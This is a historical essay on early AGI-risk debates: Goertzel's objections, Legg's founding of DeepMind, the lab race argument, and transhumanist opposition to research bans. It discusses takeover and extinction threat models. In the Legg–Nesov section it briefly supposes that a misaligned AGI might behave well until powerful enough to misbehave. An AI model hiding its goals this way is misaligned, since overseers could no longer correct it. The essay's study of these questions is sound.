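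The plan depends on a gradual takeoff, because an AGI that jumped from toddler to superintelligence would leave no time for the decision. Goertzel listed a pause as one of humanity's options, but near the end of the essay he wrote that people would not voluntarily halt technological progress. If this is true, researchers who found that AGIs were dangerous would have no way of stopping everyone else, a problem he did not discuss. Early AGIs would also make AGI seem more valuable and show other people how to build it. Goertzel did see this danger, and worried that "nasty people" would misuse the early systems or rush to build a superhuman one.

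Goertzel thought that refusing to build AGI would also lead to deaths, because many people die every day and an AGI might cure their diseases and protect them from other technologies. He suggested that anyone who delayed beneficial AGI because of speculative fears was "killing my grandma."

### The replies

Readers on the forum LessWrong, which grew out of Yudkowsky's writing, discussed the essay at length. Several found it odd that Goertzel had needed to construct the argument himself, since his version was exactly what they had been reading for years. Others thought he had a point, and that if nobody could link him to one well-organised statement of the case, the institute should urgently write one. Goertzel said his conversations with the institute's supporters always ended the same way. They told him his AGI would almost certainly kill everyone, and when he asked why, they said the argument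 was too complex to set out and sent him to read the blog.

Somebody recommended a two-page conference paper as an introduction, but two pages could not establish premises as large as these. More than a year later, *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* gave a fuller statement in reply to Goertzel, though its author still called it informal and short of references. So Goertzel was right about the state of the written case in 2010. The argument could still be correct, but the state of the written case explains why someone who had read nearly everything Yudkowsky wrote could remain unconvinced.

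His critics had a stronger argument about the fragility of values. One pointed out that the main danger was programmers failing to give an AGI human values in the first place, rather than the AGI starting with those values and later losing them. The task was very hard, and most programmers underestimated the difficulty. Goertzel could hardly deny this, since he had described human values as too fuzzy and changeable to write down. His evidence that they were robust came from human history, in which the people whose values changed were always human, so we can learn little from it about a machine that starts with different values.

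Goertzel gave his best reply to the first premise in a later exchange, after Anna Salamon of the institute repeated that a mind chosen at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He was right, so the institute needed an argument about the mistakes that careful programmers make. A LessWrong commenter had supplied one in 2010. Untested parts of a program almost always turn out to have bugs, even in accounting software, and programmers cannot safely test whether a self-improving AGI will kill everyone. They also cannot rely on the AGI to repair itself, because it may disagree with them about what counts as a bug.

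Goertzel's critics had a much weaker case on the speed of takeoff. They could describe how an AGI might improve itself too fast for anyone to intervene, but they had no evidence that this was likely. Goertzel had no evidence for his gradual path either, and he admitted that he could not estimate the odds. He and Yudkowsky had postponed this same disagreement in October 2000.

The critics could have granted him most of his doubts and still objected to his plan. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Goertzel gave each of the last three premises an even chance, taking the earlier ones as true, and that disaster requires all of them. The chance of disaster is then

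0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

This is far from "highly likely", so he would be right to reject the Scary Idea as he had defined it. But few people would accept a one-in-eight chance of human extinction if they could reduce it. The argument about his grandmother does not settle the matter. For people now alive, a year of delay is roughly as bad as one percentage point of risk, so it would be worth waiting about twelve years to remove this risk. By the same calculation, it would be better to build without a safe design if one would take fifty years or never come, and Goertzel thought that it would never come.

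Another commenter saw many options between waiting for a formal proof and building an AGI in the hope that it would turn out well. AI researchers at the time published everything and took no precautions, and this commenter wanted them to move towards proof even if they never reached it. Goertzel had made his case easier by arguing against people who demanded certainty. He had less to say to somebody who wanted him to keep his code private or test each version for longer, and OpenCog's code was open to everyone. One reader also asked how the Scary Idea differed from Goertzel's own fear that someone might hastily build a superhuman AGI that then did harm of its own accord. The main difference was that Goertzel expected the carelessness to come from other developers.

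Goertzel had also claimed Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil as fellow doubters. He gave no evidence about Bostrom in the essay, and a reader asked for some. Bostrom's published view in 2002 was between the two sides, since he took the danger seriously but ranked several other dangers above it.

In January 2012 the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, tried to find out where the disagreement began. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he listed the points on which he thought they agreed, including that AGI was likely within the century, might destroy humanity and would need careful effort to turn out well. Goertzel said that in his practical work he treated a system's intelligence as separate from its goals, so an AGI could be highly intelligent while rearranging every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. But he felt this was a stupid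 goal, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and hoped for a theory of intelligence that would explain why.

Muehlhauser answered that the goal was stupid only by Goertzel's standards, and that an AGI with that goal would have no reason to share those standards. Yudkowsky had given up a similar hope years earlier. Goertzel offered his hope only as an intuition, but it may have made him less afraid of what he was building. He has continued the work, and in Goertzel (2021) he listed himself as chairman of the OpenCog Foundation and chief executive of SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services.

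## Shane Legg and the founding of DeepMind

Shane Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, but he came to worry about AGI much more than Goertzel, who kept building because he thought disaster unlikely. Legg thought a superintelligent machine might well kill everyone, yet in 2010 he co-founded DeepMind to build one. He expected somebody to build a powerful AGI before anyone had proved how to make one safe, and he wanted that first machine to be as safe as possible.

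### From Webmind to a theory of superintelligence

Legg trained in mathematics and worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before returning to academia in 2003, according to the Oxford Martin School seminar notice *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence*. NZEDGE's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* lists Adaptive Intelligence among his employers. This was probably Peter Voss's Adaptive AI. In the early 2000s, Legg suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel as a book title.

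Legg had heard Yudkowsky speak in New York in about 2000. In a comment on one of Yudkowsky's essays, Legg recalled getting the impression that Yudkowsky thought a singularity could really happen within ten years. If so, Legg wrote, he could understand why Yudkowsky would not want to spend those ten years trying, and probably failing, to define "right".

Legg did his doctorate in Switzerland under Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that learns to act as well as possible in any environment where a general agent can do so. AIXI assumes infinite computing power, so nobody can build it, but researchers can prove things about it. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, used the same theory to measure intelligence, which he defined as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is

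Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V,

where the sum runs over all environments that a computer could simulate. *V* is the reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count for more. One with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, four times that of one with a twelve-bit description.

The formula measures how well an agent collects rewards, whatever the rewards are for, so a machine could score very highly and still have goals that were terrible for people. Bostrom had made this point with RatioBot, and Yudkowsky accepted it only in 2002. When Yudkowsky described his discovery in 2008, Legg commented that he did not see "what the big deal is", perhaps because he had always thought about AI in terms of equations and algorithms.

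Most of the thesis is mathematics, but in its last three pages of discussion Legg considered whether building intelligent machines is a good idea. He argued that people should prepare early, because by the time such machines seemed close it would be too late to think the issues through. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert a disaster and bring great prosperity. He did not say researchers should stop. The thesis won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian supporters.

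Legg's comments on Yudkowsky's essays show that he did not expect a superintelligence to be kind. He thought it would study human morality whether it meant to deliver people into paradise or to eliminate them like a disease, because understanding people would help it achieve its goals. He also defended a more limited machine that would only look for patterns in enormous amounts of data and might, for example, predict financial markets. But when another reader suggested that such a program might start treating the outside world as part of its own computation, Legg agreed that the line between the two kinds of system could be very thin, and wrote that if so, "this would really be bad news."

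### Legg, Yudkowsky and Nesov in September 2008

Three months after his university accepted the thesis, Legg questioned Yudkowsky's plan in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, the essay in which Yudkowsky described giving up the race. As Legg understood it, Yudkowsky meant to find an extremely robust solution to Friendliness and only then build a powerful AGI. Legg thought this was risky because people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also thought somebody else would probably build the first powerful AGI before they finished.

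The history of Friendly AI gave some support to his point about designs. When Goertzel tried to fit Yudkowsky's proposal to Novamente, he noticed that an AI's idea of Friendliness might drift. A theorist who had never looked at such a program might have missed the problem.

Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was not a separate task to finish before starting on AGI. He wrote that problems in Friendly AI were AGI problems with large parts of the solution space ruled out as unstable, and that "do the right thing" was the whole AI rather than a module in it. He said he had already worked out a handful of basic problems that looked like "automatic killers", and that AGI researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He thought researchers had to forget about rivals and time pressure to see the difficulty.

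Legg answered that this made Yudkowsky's position worse. Yudkowsky's group, he said, was one small group among many, and it was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. If it did not succeed first, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

If Yudkowsky is right that safety is part of an AGI's basic design, the theorists cannot simply hand a finished solution to whichever project is about to succeed, as one reader hoped they might. The builders also cannot add safety to a nearly finished machine, and Legg was relying on being able to do something like that.

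Vladimir Nesov pressed this second point, telling Legg that there was no reason to reach a bad outcome faster and that beating other projects mattered only to somebody who could offer a better result. Legg thought offering a better result might not be hard, because most of the AI researchers he talked to considered AGI safety "nuts", he wrote, including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If somebody was going to switch one on, he would prefer a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost certainly would because nobody had considered safety.

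Nesov said that a plan known to have even a 1% chance of success would count as a design for Friendly AI, though perhaps not a very good one, and that people should use it if the alternative was near-certain doom. But he wanted to know why anyone should believe the chance was as high as 1%. He thought a team that really understood its design would usually be nearly sure it would work, and a team without that understanding would have a negligible chance. Even a correct goal would be useless if the AI lost track of it after a trillion steps.

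The two sides made different assumptions about how much a little safety work achieves. The table applies the race formula from 2001 to invented figures, and every rival's AI in it has a 1% chance of being safe.

| Plan | Chance of finishing first | Chance that its own AI is safe | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the theory, then build | 1% | 90% | 1.9% |
| Build, and late safety work helps | 20% | 10% | 2.8% |
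| Build, and late safety work achieves nothing | 20% | 1% | 1.0% |

Legg's plan is better than Yudkowsky's if working on a nearly finished design can raise its chance of being safe above about 5.5%. Legg therefore had to show that partial precautions give partial protection. Nesov's comparison with a 150-bit key implied that they do not, because someone with most of the bits is still locked out.

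Legg had a possible answer to this, though he gave it in a different discussion. Yudkowsky had proposed measuring a mind's power by how small a target it could hit in a large space of possibilities. Legg objected that even a tiny target in a gigantic space is easy to find if the space slopes towards it. A key offers no slope, because a guess with 149 correct bits opens the lock no better than a random one. Engineers usually have a slope to follow, because a slightly better bridge stands slightly longer and they can learn from the difference. But a misaligned AGI might behave well until it was powerful enough to misbehave, in which case engineers would lose the slope when they needed it. Neither man could settle this in 2008, because there was no AGI to test.

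Yudkowsky's side also had something to prove. A finished theory saves nobody if all the builders ignore it, so he needed either to win or to persuade the winner. He could make up for a very small chance of winning if he could persuade others. If the theorists had a one-in-ten chance of getting the leading project to adopt a design that was 90% safe, the chance of a good outcome would be

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 9.9%,

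which is better than anything in the table. Legg was therefore wrong to assume that a group which finishes second changes nothing, unless its work is useless to the group in front.

Towards the end, Legg grew impatient with talk of what "Nature" would do to people. He countered that devotion to Friendly AI theory would not protect anyone either if a rival project got there first. He repeated that people should "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI", since that machine would probably decide the outcome, and asked for a concrete case in which Nesov would not want to.

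Nesov had no objection if the builders halted the launch of their AGI while somebody developed a Friendly design from it. He said that anyone who convinced the leading project of the danger and got permission to halt the launch would have taken that project out of the race. If they had only a month and no workable plan, he saw no point in calling what they did "maximising" anything. This narrowed the disagreement a good deal, since both men would have welcomed a careful person inside the leading project, provided that person could stop it.

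### A company to build AGI

In a blog post written before he started DeepMind, Legg argued that the Singularity Institute was almost certain to fail because it was betting on one highly constrained approach. He wanted it to act like a venture capital firm for AGI, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety. Once one team began to make serious progress, the institute would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

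This would have given safety researchers access to a real design, as Legg wanted. But it left most of the safety work until the team had the most to gain from continuing and its competitors were probably closest behind.

In the autumn of 2009, Legg was a researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit in London. He gave a talk that season, and the notice for it, Upcoming's *Machine super intelligence*, ends its list of topics with "Is building a super intelligent machine a good idea?" In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer he had met at Gatsby.

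They needed an investor willing to fund years of research towards a goal that most scientists considered absurd. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was already a major donor to the Singularity Institute. Hassabis and Legg both spoke at its Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010 and used the trip to approach him. Yudkowsky reportedly introduced them. Hassabis, who had been a chess prodigy, has said that he caught Thiel's interest by talking about chess instead of pitching the company. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors. The institute's conference and one of its main donors had helped start a company whose strategy Yudkowsky had rejected two years earlier.

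Legg was no more optimistic once he had a company. In a 2011 interview, which NZEDGE describes as very candid, he was asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. He took this to mean extinction within about a year of human-level AI and answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He did not think anybody had a good estimate. These figures apply only if the AI is badly made, so if there were an even chance of that, the overall risk would be between 2.5% and 25%.

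Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do so "pretty efficiently". But he thought it was hard to make something safe before anyone knew how it would work. He expected that the team that built a human-level AGI would probably also make it significantly superhuman, and that the machine would improve itself only after that. He therefore had more reason than Yudkowsky to think that people would still be in control at the critical moment.

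Legg also thought that too few people were aware of the danger, but he worried that greater awareness might lead to an arms race if large companies or governments secretly began to panic.

In 2011 Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster. At the end of that year he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. Nobody had built one by the end of 2019, though separate programs could do each of these things. DeepMind's Gato, which used one network to play games, describe pictures and control a robot arm, came fairly close in 2022.

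In a December 2025 interview for Google DeepMind's podcast, Legg still gave even odds that a "minimal" AGI would exist by 2028. That April, he and his colleagues had published a long paper on AGI safety, in which they accepted that AGI could cause severe harm to humanity and might arrive by 2030. Because there might be little time, they concentrated on precautions that developers could quickly add to existing methods. Legg had recommended a very similar approach to Yudkowsky in 2008.

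### The laboratories that followed

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, it paid $400 million, and DeepMind made the sale conditional on a promise to set up an AI ethics board. The condition shows that the founders took the risk seriously enough to bargain over it. But Google never publicly named the board's members, and DeepMind now belonged to one of the large companies whose involvement Legg had worried about three years earlier. Hibbard had warned in 2003 that well-meaning researchers would sell their ideas and that the owners would then decide how to use them.

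The sale also alarmed other people. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to be developed anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In 2021 a group that had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. All three laboratories had founders who said AGI could be extremely dangerous, and each group had a reason to think it would be safer under their own control.

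At first sight this confirms the race argument, since the competitors did not wait. Legg was also right that the Singularity Institute would not be the first to build an AGI, as it never built one. Yudkowsky hoped that people clever enough to build an AGI would see the danger and slow down. That hope looks less realistic because Legg saw the danger before he started.

But a careful builder can also prompt others to compete, which the race argument leaves out. OpenAI's founders, for example, were responding to DeepMind. The argument also assumes that the competitors are careless, though several of them had read the same warnings and hired people to work on safety. The less the builders differ in how careful they are, the less it matters which of them wins.

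To see how the two effects combine, imagine that the other laboratories' AIs have a 30% chance of being safe. DeepMind's has a 40% chance, and DeepMind has a one-in-five chance of finishing first. Its presence raises the chance of a good outcome from 30% to

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 32%.

If the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and this lowers every AI's chance of being safe by more than two percentage points, DeepMind has made things worse, even though it is the most careful laboratory in the race. Its presence would help more if its rivals were less careful. If the others had only a 10% chance of being safe, joining would raise the total to 16%, and the hurry would have to lower safety by six points to cancel the benefit.

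Legg can reply that other companies would have pursued AGI anyway once computers were fast enough, and that without DeepMind they might have employed fewer people who cared about safety. This may be true, but nobody can observe how fast Google or Altman would have moved if Thiel had turned Legg down.

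## The opponents of human enhancement and the transhumanists' common defence

Goertzel, Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to build a superintelligence, but all three wanted one. In the early 2000s, transhumanists faced critics who thought nobody should build one, or that people should not try to improve on human nature at all. Transhumanists called most of these critics Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, or bioconservatives, meaning people who wanted to restrict human enhancement on moral or social grounds.

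Bill Joy mainly feared that new technologies would kill everyone. Leon Kass feared what would happen if they worked, so his objection would apply in full to a pill that safely doubled the human lifespan, while most of Joy's would not.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, so critics could not plausibly say that he didn't understand technology. Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April issue of *Wired* magazine, that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons for two reasons. Their products might copy themselves, so a small accident could grow into a huge one. These technologies would also require no rare materials or large facilities, so a few people with the right knowledge could cause mass destruction.

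Joy cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30%. That is 100,000 times higher than the three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world that, Joy noted, physicists had calculated before going ahead with the first atomic test.

Joy considered two ways of living with the danger. People could settle space, but they would leave most of humanity behind and might take the problem with them. They could build a shield of defensive nanomachines, as Drexler had suggested, but the shield might attack the biosphere like a faulty immune system. That left relinquishment, or giving up certain kinds of research. Inspectors would have to check companies' laboratories and computer networks, and scientists would swear an oath and report colleagues who broke it.

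Joy's main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the international convention that followed in 1972. This precedent is weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. Joy also admitted that his own proposal would be harder to enforce, since the new technologies had commercial uses that biological weapons lacked.

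He also raised worries like Kass's. He doubted that an uploaded person would still be human and thought genetic engineering might divide people into unequal species. But he said his major concern about genetic engineering was that somebody would use it to make a plague.

The Extropians began discussing the essay on 14 March in a thread called "Luddites are everywhere!" Max More quoted a message from one member who found it "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was surprised only by who had written it. Ken Clements, who had just read the essay, expected it to be "a watershed event."

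### Fukuyama, Kass and McKibben

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights depend on a shared human nature. If rich parents could buy their children better minds and bodies, he thought, the enhanced might claim greater rights and everyone else would have less basis for resisting. When *Foreign Policy* magazine asked several thinkers in 2004 to name the world's most dangerous idea, he chose transhumanism. He added that human faults and virtues are closely connected, so trying to remove jealousy might damage the capacity for love.

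People already differ greatly in intelligence and health, and liberal societies still give them equal rights. Fukuyama therefore needed to show why engineered differences would be worse. His best answer is that the same families could buy advantages for generations and accumulate them, whereas natural advantages are distributed by chance.

Kass, a physician and bioethicist, chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, on which Fukuyama served. In 1997 he had written that disgust at human cloning might express a wisdom that people cannot fully put into words. The council's report *Beyond Therapy* (2003) gave more explicit reasons. It argued that an athlete who relies on drugs may run faster, but the achievement is less fully the athlete's own. It also argued that people who expected to live much longer might lose the urgency that leads them to marry, have children and finish their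 work.

The environmental writer Bill McKibben made a similar argument about achievement in *Enough* (2003). He thought a runner with engineered genes could never know how much of a good race was due to effort. He also expected an arms race in which parents felt obliged to upgrade their children because other parents were doing so, and each improvement soon became obsolete. This resembles the race argument about AI, since each parent has a reason to go ahead if the others will. McKibben concluded that everyone should stop together. He accepted gene therapy for sick people but opposed altering the genes that children inherit.

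### One list of enemies

Max More initially treated Joy's two worries separately. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he left Joy's remarks about losing our humanity for another essay and answered the proposal to give up research. He thought that six billion people would never agree to it, and that a partial ban would disarm responsible people while leaving dangerous technologies to everyone else. He therefore argued that open societies should develop these technologies faster and work on defences. This was again the race argument, which Yudkowsky used in much the same form to oppose regulation of AI.

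Max More granted that transhumanists had to keep working on the danger of "unfriendly AI", and wanted more thought about how to limit a runaway superintelligence. But he also objected to relinquishment on moral grounds. He called ageing and death a "serial extinction" that was already happening, and argued that halting research would prolong it. Even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, he wrote, it might still be the wrong choice, because mere survival was not enough. This was no longer an argument about safety, and it did not apply to people who wanted to delay a dangerous machine for ten years, because they were not asking humanity to settle for mere survival.

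A year later the institute's leaders were grouping all their critics together. The introduction to Extro-5, the institute's June 2001 conference, named Joy alongside Prince Charles, fundamentalist Christians and a bioethicist who wanted to make longevity research "socially despicable" (Humanity+, *Remembering Conferences on high-tech, bio-tech, and other heady things*). At the conference Natasha Vita-More announced the Progress Action Coalition, or Pro-Act. Its opponents ranged from Joy to Greenpeace and the Green party, according to *Techies vs. Neo-Luddites* (Angelica, 2001). Greg Burch, a lawyer and the institute's vice-president, said that conflict with people like Kass was unavoidable because they relied on an irrational "moral disgust". An audience member drew applause for saying that opponents of the new technologies had the blood of billions on their hands.

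Transhumanists had a political reason to treat their critics as a group, since some critics did work together. The journalist Ronald Bailey pointed out that environmentalists and opponents of abortion were supporting the same bill to ban human cloning. But supporting the same bill did not make their arguments the same, and a defence of stem-cell research has no bearing on whether a self-improving AI would be safe.

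Vita-More was more conciliatory than Burch. She told Angelica that many of the critics' concerns were "valid to a degree", and she had talked to people at Greenpeace and the Green Party before her speech. A message quoted by another list member gave the coalition's current issues, which included stem cells, cloning, nanotechnology and globalisation, but not AI. Vita-More (2001), in *ANNOUNCE*, included AI among the achievements that people might celebrate in 2030.

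Yet Extro-5 also had a panel called "Ensuring Friendly Super-Intelligence", with Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg among the speakers, and the Singularity Institute was one of the sponsors. The Extropians were willing to talk with people who meant to build AI about how it could go wrong.

### Why warnings sounded hostile

Yudkowsky had grown up with the same view of technology's opponents. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalled his father saying that present-day regulators would have banned cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle responded to people who predicted famine and resource exhaustion. He came to see history as a long fight between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination, anaesthetics and steam engines.

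He particularly distrusted people who took a middle position. When someone observed that technology had risks as well as benefits, he assumed they wanted easy applause or were secretly trying to regulate it out of existence. Departing from "full speed ahead" would have felt like joining them.

In 2008 he still thought this suspicion had some basis. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevented 5,000 casualties a year by keeping out harmful medicines and caused 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. A reader objected that the estimate left out all the worthless medicines that nobody tried to sell because they could never win approval. Another thought it a mistake to generalise from medicine to all technology. Doctors can stop prescribing a drug when patients start to die, and a rule based on such cases is no guide to handling an error that kills everybody.

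Yudkowsky dated his first doubts to 1997 or 1998, when other technophiles were saying that defence against nanotechnological weapons would be easy. Some talked of unassailable diamond walls. He replied that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and while arguing he noticed that humanity could die out. But little else in his thinking changed. He still intended to build AI as fast as possible, now in order to finish before nanotechnology arrived.

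This is one man's recollection ten years later, but it fits his opposition in 2000 to regulating even nanotechnology. He found it easier to accept that a technology was deadly than to accept the remedy his opponents recommended.

### The Vital Progress Summit

The Extropy Institute's main response to Kass's council was the Vital Progress Summit, which Vita-More chaired online from 15 to 29 February 2004. The institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004) promised a policy statement against *Beyond Therapy* and a reply to the precautionary principle, the rule that people should guard against possible harm before scientists have established its cause. Keynote speakers would write statements, a second group would debate them, and other participants could comment.

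The thirteen advertised keynote speakers included More, Kurzweil, Minsky and Bailey, along with the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, the geneticist Lee Silver and Michael West, who ran a cloning company. They also included Robert Freitas, who had studied the dangers of self-copying machines, and Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom was on the list. In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) called technology a "double-edged sword" that brought "new and salient dangers", so not all the speakers denied the risks, but the summit was about medicine and biotechnology.

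More turned the discussions into a general rule, the proactionary principle. Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), a May post on a life-extension website, welcomed it as an answer to "luddite groups". In his own *The Proactionary Principle*, More argued that the precautionary principle assumes the worst about new technology and ignores the harm that restrictions do. For example, a country that refuses genetically modified crops may go hungry. He also complained that people fear synthetic chemicals more than natural ones, although a chemical's source makes no difference to its effects.

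The first version, a draft for public comment, had seven clauses. The table applies them to a proposed limit on building superintelligence, a case More did not discuss in the draft.

| More's clause | Applied to a limit on superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 1. People who propose restrictions bear the burden of proof. | Critics must show that the project is dangerous. Its builders need not show that it is safe. |
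| 2. Judge risks by available science, not popular perception. | Public alarm does not count, but in 2004 there was almost no relevant science. |
| 3. Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. | Disease and ageing come first. |
| 4. Treat technological and natural risks alike. | A death caused by AI counts the same as a death from old age. |
| 5. Count the opportunities lost by giving up a technology. | Critics must include the cures that a superintelligence might have found. |
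| 6. Restrict only if harm is both severe and significantly probable, allow for people's ability to adapt, and keep the limits proportionate. | Extinction is severe and nobody can adapt to it, but critics must still show that it is probable enough. |
| 7. When choosing between restrictions, put lethal, immediate, more certain and irreversible threats first. | Extinction is lethal and irreversible, but it may look distant and uncertain. |

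### The burden of proof and the last mistake

The first clause matters most when evidence is scarce, because whoever bears the burden of proof then loses. Goertzel argued in 2010 that nobody could estimate the danger of AGI without experimenting on early versions. Under More's principle, those experiments could go ahead despite the lack of evidence. They would be stopped under the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, which More quoted as a typical precautionary rule, because it puts the burden on the person proposing the activity. Leitl had also put the burden on the proposer in 2002, when he told Yudkowsky that because his plan would change everyone's life, he had to show it was safe.

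More's principle mentions irreversible harm only in the seventh clause, which helps people choose between restrictions. Irreversibility does not shift the burden of proof or lower the probability that critics must establish under the sixth clause before any restriction is justified.

The principle also gives conflicting advice. More wanted measures with a high "expectation value", the standard Yudkowsky had used to compare policies. Suppose that a disease will certainly kill a million people, and that a new machine has a 1% chance of killing all six billion people then alive. The machine's expected toll is

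0.01 × 6 billion = 60 million deaths.

By this standard the machine is sixty times as important as the disease, but under the third clause, the disease comes first because the machine is only a hypothetical risk.

Max More recommended "learning by acting", and preferred compensation and repair to prohibition. This is sensible for most technologies. His examples of excessive caution, such as campaigns against pesticides and chlorine, involve mistakes that people can survive and correct. Bostrom had pointed out in 2002, however, that extinction allows no trial and error. More also praised the common law for making people pay for the harm they cause, but Joy had already cited David Forrest's point that no developer could pay for destroying the biosphere.

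More's criticism works best against rules that forbid everything not proven harmless. It is less effective against the Rio Declaration of 1992, which he also quoted, because the declaration applies to serious or irreversible damage and calls only for cost-effective precautions. A rule for AI could combine the two approaches, putting the burden of proof on critics where people can correct a mistake and on builders where they cannot. Somebody would still have to decide which mistakes could be corrected, and the rule would not solve the problem of rivals in other countries.

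### How far the common enemy united them

If outside opposition united transhumanists, they should have played down their own disputes as it grew. Burch came close to asking for this in September 2000, when he warned, in a message that J. R. Molloy quoted, that the opponents of science were better organised, had a more unified ideology, and might delay technologies that Extropians considered inevitable. In June 2001 another member called the Luddites a "HUGE threat", and Harvey Newstrom replied with an invitation to join Pro-Act. Burch and the other member wanted more activism, but neither asked anyone to postpone an internal argument. Molloy did not share their alarm, because he expected Asian countries to develop the technologies anyway.

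The best evidence for the common-enemy explanation concerns James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist who was secretary of the World Transhumanist Association. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), Hughes reported that the Extropians' first reaction to the association had been "tense", but that the Extropy Institute had since affiliated with it. In April 2002 he warned both groups about the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposed human genetic enhancement, and called it "our specific political opposite." Burch, whose politics were very different from Hughes's, agreed at once and saw the beginnings of an "Iron Triangle" of left-liberals, Greens and religious traditionalists.

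Opponents also helped to define the transhumanists as a group. *ENTROPIAN ALERT! Another warning for us to organize*, a message from early 2001, quoted the activist Rich Hayes describing a rising movement that celebrated a "techno-eugenic posthuman future". *Advocates for transhuman*, a page by the Center for Genetics and Society, accused transhumanists of sharing the old eugenicists' obsession with creating superior people.

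But the quarrels went on. Hughes had published his paper only a month before he and Burch agreed about the enemy, and much of it attacked the Extropians. He called their politics elitist and described the singularity as a "techno-Rapture" that would raise up a technical elite and probably wipe out everybody else. He cited a poll in which 56% of the Extropians who answered called themselves libertarians or anarchists. He also wrote that they generally dismissed talk of catastrophe. This was unfair, because Bostrom, den Otter and Leitl had argued about extinction on the Extropians' list for years.

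Other transhumanists had also criticised the Extropians' politics. In *The Extropian Creed* (2000), Goertzel, later the head of OpenCog, described people who wanted to advance every technology as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. The same year, Hughes revealed that a group of linked transhumanist websites included a neo-Nazi one. Members argued about whether to expel it, and some warned that association with Nazism would be a public-relations disaster. The owner then disbanded the group. In early 2002 the World Transhumanist Association voted to condemn racialism and to declare the neo-Nazi site's founder unacceptable.

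Some members disliked the common defence. Samantha Atkins asked Burch how he meant to answer the critics' arguments once he had finished "labelling and pigeon-holing them". He replied that nobody could understand culture and politics without some system of classification. She had also asked what Pro-Act's plan was, because in June 2001 she had seen little more than a one-page website.

The dispute over AI also continued. Yudkowsky and Leitl argued about a ban in June 2002, two months after Burch announced his Iron Triangle, and Hibbard attacked the Singularity Institute in May 2003. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, while the president's council was still active.

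The common enemy therefore explains why organisations with different politics cooperated against restrictions on biotechnology. It did not keep them quiet about AI, but it may have affected what people were willing to conclude. Anyone who thought that AI might kill everyone could say so on a panel at Extro-5, but anyone who wanted to slow it down was recommending something close to what Joy recommended. Leitl was one of the few who openly agreed with Joy.

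## The Extropy Institute closes and the World Transhumanist Association takes up existential risk

In May 2006 the Extropy Institute announced that it was closing. Three years later the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom had co-founded, adopted a declaration calling for urgent work on existential risks. The two organisations shared many members and quarrelled mostly about politics, so these events do not show that the transhumanists who wanted speed had lost to those who feared extinction. The association did much less about existential risk than a reader of its declaration would expect, and a new institute at Oxford did most of that work.

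### "Essentially completed"

Natasha Vita-More, by then the Extropy Institute's president, announced its closure on its mailing list on 3 May. In *Extropy Institute's Future*, Vita-More (2006) wrote that the board had voted unanimously to close and that the institute considered its mission "essentially completed". The founders had wanted to develop a philosophy, encourage debate about improving the human condition and build a culture of activists. As evidence of success, she listed the institute's journal, the Principles of Extropy, five conferences, the mailing lists and the Vital Progress Summit. The website would become a library.

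She also pointed members to a strategic plan that put the proactionary principle "first and foremost", as the idea most likely to be useful in future. She hoped the principle would narrow the gap between conservatives and people who favoured progress. Her letter did not mention AI or human extinction. More kept promoting the principle after the closure, and published a new version of *The Proactionary Principle* in March 2008.

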